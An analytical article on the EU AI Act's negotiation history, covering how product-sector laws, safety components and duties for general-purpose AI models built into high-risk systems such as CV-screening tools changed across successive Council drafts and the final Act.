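In the talks on the Digital Omnibus, Parliament proposed to abolish Section A and move all its laws to Section B. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices would then have dealt with AI almost entirely under their own sector's law. The Council's mandate kept both sections and relied on guidelines about combining procedures. On 1 April 2026 the presidency found no support among member states for what it called a "radical change in the regulatory architecture".

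The argument for the move is that two laws can regulate the same risk. The European Parliament and Council accept that the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation might overlap, and they cite the specific nature of the machinery sector. Critics had also complained that manufacturers would have to assess every fundamental right in the EU's Charter, even for a machine that affects few of them. The presidency thought they had misread the Act but offered to clarify the point.

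The presidency argued against moving product laws to Section B, saying that the sectors concerned would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. It also expected the rules to diverge between sectors and technical standards to be delayed further. The first argument is the strongest, because such a move removes the direct duties at once, while their replacements depend on later legislation.

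The presidency therefore offered Parliament a package of smaller changes and asked governments whether they would also concede some sectors, such as machinery. The outcome was close to that last option, with machinery moving to Section B and the other laws staying in Section A. To prevent a gap, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the rules for Section A products start to apply. The Act sets no such deadline for cars or aviation.

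For products still in Section A, a new Article 2(13) partly revives Parliament's idea from 2023. It requires the Commission, by August 2027, to limit AI Act duties that overlap with sector law giving equivalent or better protection. The presidency had proposed doing this only for the technical requirements, through implementing acts, which a committee of national officials supervises. The final text uses delegated acts, which Parliament can also block, and extends to the duties in Articles 17 to 25. The Commission could therefore set aside parts of Article 25, including the rules on suppliers, if a sector's law has equivalent provisions.

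The two institutions also disagreed on how to narrow the term "safety component". Parliament wanted to amend the classification rules in Article 6 so that functions such as user assistance, efficiency and convenience would not count. The presidency preferred to change the definition in Article 3(14), to keep all the conditions in one place. The final regulation does both. It also disregards outside assessments required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

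The effect is limited because a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Lift software meant only to shorten waiting times is a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open, however the provider describes its purpose. Without this exception, providers could have avoided the high-risk rules by presenting a function as a convenience.

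Moving machinery also changes the division of duties. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include the provider's duties on risk management, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 25 or the deployer's duties in Article 26. A machine maker that buys an AI safety component will therefore have no right under the AI Act to a written agreement with its supplier. The factory that runs the machine will have no duty under the Act to assign trained staff to oversee that component, although workplace-safety law will still apply.

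## General-purpose AI built into high-risk systems

A company can build software for screening job applications by taking another company's language model, adding instructions and a ranking function, and selling the result as a recruitment tool. Screening applicants is a high-risk use. The recruitment firm chose that use, and the model's developer may not know of it, since other customers use the same model to draft letters or answer complaints. The firm, in turn, may not know what data the developer trained the model on, and it cannot inspect or repair the model if it has access only through an online interface.

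Product law does not readily settle who has which duties here, because they depend on the purpose for which a company sells a product. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose AI. Under it, the recruitment firm would have been the provider, with all the high-risk duties, while a non-binding recital said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate". The Council tried three solutions in little more than a year.

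### From Article 52a to Articles 4a to 4c

Slovenia's draft of November 2021 placed the duties on whoever gave a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. Such a system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", according to the recital quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), so selling one triggered no duties. Under the new Article 52a, a company became the provider if it marketed the system for a high-risk purpose or built it into a high-risk system, whether or not it changed the software. Even an employer that used a general chatbot to rank applicants became a provider. The draft made clear who was responsible, but it did not require the developer to help that company comply.

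The French presidency deleted Article 52a in May 2022 and proposed Articles 4a to 4c, which the Council of the EU circulated with the stated aim of sharing responsibilities more fairly. If customers might use a general-purpose system in a high-risk way, its developer would have had to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions, and accuracy and security. France left out the requirements on automatic logs and human oversight, which depend heavily on the design of the finished product.

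These requirements depend on knowing a system's purpose, so Article 4b(6) required developers to read "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. The developer of a language model would have had to consider the risks of hiring, credit scoring and police work together. France exempted small and medium-sized companies from all of Article 4b, including its duty to inform customers. A recruitment firm that built on a start-up's model would therefore have been no better off than under Slovenia's draft.

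In September 2022 the Czech presidency withdrew the direct requirements. Under the draft circulated by the Council of the European Union, the Commission would instead carry out an impact assessment and then adopt an implementing act adapting the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The presidency also tightened the exemption for smaller companies so that a large developer could not avoid the rules by working through a small affiliate.

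### The general approach of December 2022

The Council of the European Union defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation, image recognition or question answering. The definition included open-source software. Article 4a applied regardless of whether the developer supplied a pre-trained model and whether the customer trained it further.

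Article 4b applied if customers might use the system as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Commission had to adopt its implementing act within 18 months of the regulation's entry into force, and the technical requirements would apply only from the date set by that act. Missing the deadline would therefore delay the developer's duties, and the later delay to the technical standards suggests this was a real risk. The implementing act could also go further than France's draft, since it could draw on all the high-risk requirements, including those on logs and human oversight.

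Developers would then assess their own systems, without an outside body. They would have to check the technical documentation against the requirements and confirm that their development process and plans for monitoring after sale matched the documentation. The Council exempted them from checking their quality management system, which other providers had to do in a self-assessment.

Article 4b(5) required developers to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on their technology and to give them the "necessary information", while protecting trade secrets "as appropriate". The duty to inform these customers did not depend on the implementing act. The Commission could specify what information was necessary, but did not have to.

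A developer could avoid all of Article 4b by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. Article 4c required the exclusion to be made in good faith and disregarded it if the developer had sufficient reasons to think customers might misuse the system. Read strictly, this condition leaves little of the exemption, because the developer of any popular language model can expect someone to sort CVs with it, while a lenient reading would let developers avoid the article by adding one sentence to their instructions. A developer that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures against it, whereas France had required action only against "statistically significant trends".

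The recruitment firm would become a provider under Article 23a(1)(e), which covered anyone who marketed a general-purpose system, or put it into service, as a high-risk system or as part of one. Unlike the rules on rebranding and substantial modification, this rule did not release the original provider from its duties. Both companies would therefore be providers, the developer with the adapted duties for its general-purpose system and the recruitment firm with the full duties for its tool.

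### Objections to the Council's approach

Much of the software industry wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act. In a joint statement of September 2022, the software trade association BSA (2022) and nine other groups called on the EU to keep the Act's risk-based approach, which bases duties on how a technology is used. Morrison (2022) reported in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* that the groups also warned of harm to open-source developers.

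The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) argued more precisely the following month that developers often cannot see how customers use their systems, so duties to manage the risks of those uses would be burdensome and "in some cases impossible". This is a good objection to Article 4b(6), which required developers to plan for every possible high-risk use. It has much less force against a duty to document the training data, which the developer knows better than anyone. The United States also had a commercial interest, since the leading providers were large American companies, as Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) noted. Part of the non-paper was already out of date, because it urged the Czech presidency to reconsider direct requirements that the presidency had replaced in September.

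The U.S. government wanted Articles 4b(5) and 4c removed if they forced developers to disclose trade secrets, and it wanted developers compensated for any disclosure. In the Council of the EU's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (2022), Belgium, supporting a Danish proposal, had suggested that developers register their general-purpose systems in the EU database, where only authorities would see the sensitive details. Where secrecy prevented disclosure, other companies could rely on the registered assessment instead of starting a new one. A recruitment firm would then have known that the developer had assessed the system, but might not have known the results.

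Belgium also wanted to require the Commission to specify what information developers must share. The Council included neither idea in its general approach, but it did accept a smaller request from Denmark and Belgium to make clear that developers of general-purpose AI could take part in regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) and voluntary codes of conduct.

Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, objected to leaving the requirements to an implementing act, arguing that they mattered too much to companies to be settled outside the legislative process. The Council replied that the Commission would first consult and assess the impact, and that member states would "keep the final say". That reassured governments, but companies still could not know what they would have to do. Parliament would also have little influence, since it cannot veto implementing acts.

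In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a study for the think tank CEPS, Engler and Renda (2022) criticised the assumption that one company puts a finished system on the market. They described seven types of value chain. In one, "software with AI model", a vendor sells a program for a specific purpose that includes code for training a model, but neither the data nor a trained model. The customer's data then shape the model, so the vendor cannot fully test it before the sale. Engler and Renda wanted the Act to discourage this arrangement for high-risk uses.

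They also wanted it to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models available only through an online interface, because such companies cannot fully observe or control what they sell. They recommended only soft commitments for the models' developers, which is consistent with the first recommendation because a firm that runs a model on its own computers needs less help from the developer. But the recruitment firm could then use only models whose developers let customers run them. The Council did not follow this advice, and its definition of general-purpose AI covered systems regardless of how developers supplied them.

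### The change from systems to models

By the time of the trilogues, Parliament had proposed duties for "foundation models" that would apply before anyone built them into a product. A model is the trained core of an AI system, and it becomes a system when a company adds, for example, an interface and instructions. The Council had regulated the systems and left the details to the Commission, while Parliament put its requirements for models directly into the law.

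In a note that the Council of the European Union circulated on 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed combining the two. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate the model, document it, and inform companies that intended to build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, would have further duties.

The presidency also kept much of the Council's earlier approach in a draft Article Z on general-purpose systems. If customers could use such a system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have to name the possible high-risk uses in the instructions and meet adapted requirements. The Commission would again set those requirements in an implementing act. A footnote made opting out harder than under Article 4c, because a provider excluding high-risk uses would also have to prevent them by technical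 means, such as by making the system refuse certain prompts.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a negotiating draft from early December 2023, dropped Article Z. It has no separate article on general-purpose systems and requires standardised evaluations only for models with systemic risk. But it improved one rule for companies further down the chain by removing an exception in the November draft that had let developers withhold information that was "already widely available".

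The final Act follows the same pattern. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that intend to build it into their systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the uses its developer accepts;
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
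- the technical means needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned them, where applicable.

The list does not include test results. A developer could describe its training data in general terms and leave out a test showing that the model rates older applicants lower. However, the general duty to explain the model's limitations should cover a serious known bias. Article 53 exempts open-source models from this information duty unless they pose systemic risk. The exempt models still fall under the rule on written supplier agreements, so the Act seems to expect an agreement from a developer whose model anyone can download, which will be hard to arrange.

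The Act's approach to general-purpose systems is close to Slovenia's 2021 solution. Article 25(1)(c) treats an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants the same way as an employer that puts any other ordinary program to a high-risk use.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune a bought-in model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats these companies separately from those that integrate a model into a product. The distinction matters because a company can become the provider of the model as well as of the system.

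Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit has a model provider's duties only for its modification. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes a large model on several thousand CVs will stay far below these limits, but it is still the provider of its high-risk recruitment tool.

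Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. A short round of training can remove a model's safeguards or introduce a bias against a group of applicants. The computing-power test makes more sense for deciding who must document the model than for deciding who is responsible for its behaviour in a particular use. The high-risk rules cover that responsibility separately.

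Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a system that it sells there, that company counts as the model's provider. It would then have to document how the model was trained, even though the original developer did the training.

The AI Office was still preparing guidance on Article 25 in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. An overview of the Commission's plans, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. CERRE wants clarity on how much the original provider must do for its customers, since companies with no high-risk products of their own may have to support other companies' compliance. A developer with thousands of business customers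 can easily send them all the same document, but it cannot help each one with testing.

### Who supervises

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2024 Act also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems when the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model. In 2025 the Commission proposed making the AI Office solely responsible for such systems, and the Council supported this in its March 2026 mandate. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in if the AI Office did not act.

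According to the Council of the European Union, by 17 April it and Parliament still disagreed on this subject only about exclusive responsibility. The presidency's compromise text gave the AI Office the same powers as a national market surveillance authority, plus one more. A single supervisor can examine the model and the application together, which helps when it is unclear where a fault lies. Parliament's concern was also reasonable, because if the AI Office had exclusive responsibility but other priorities, a national authority that received complaints about such a system could do nothing.

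Neither version affects the recruitment firm, which uses another company's model and answers to a national authority. If the model's developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool. Two competing products built on the same model could therefore have different supervisors.

### A CV-screening tool under five texts

The table shows how the duties would be divided if the recruitment firm sold its CV-screening tool under its own name. The employers that buy the tool are users, or deployers, under all five texts.

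| Text | Developer of the model | Recruitment firm | If the developer rules out all high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | No binding duties | Provider, with all high-risk duties | No change |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | No binding duties | Same, under Article 52a | No change |
| French draft, May 2022 | Meets selected high-risk requirements, assesses its own system and informs the firm, unless it is a small or medium-sized company | Same | No duties under Article 4b, if the exclusion is in good faith |
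| General approach, December 2022 | Informs the firm; other duties start with the implementing act; most smaller companies exempt | Same, under Article 23a(1)(e) | Same as in the French draft |
| AI Act, 2024 | Documents the model, informs the firm, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data; fewer duties for open-source models | Same | Duties for the model remain |

The recruitment firm has the full set of duties in every version, so the negotiations changed only how much help it could expect. The 2024 Act gives it more help than the Commission's proposal did, and the developer can no longer avoid its duties by forbidding high-risk uses. But the Act does not require the developer to manage the risks of recruitment, which the French draft would have done.

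The firm can do some of the work without the developer. It can test for discrimination by running the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age. If the scores differ, it can adjust its instructions or its ranking function, but it may be unable to fix a fault in the model itself. It will also have difficulty showing that the training data were suitable, since it knows them only from the developer's description.

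A developer that offers its model through an online interface can also replace it with a new version overnight, and the tool may then rank applicants differently even though the firm has changed nothing. The written agreement between them should therefore let the firm keep using the version it tested, or at least give it enough notice to test the new one.
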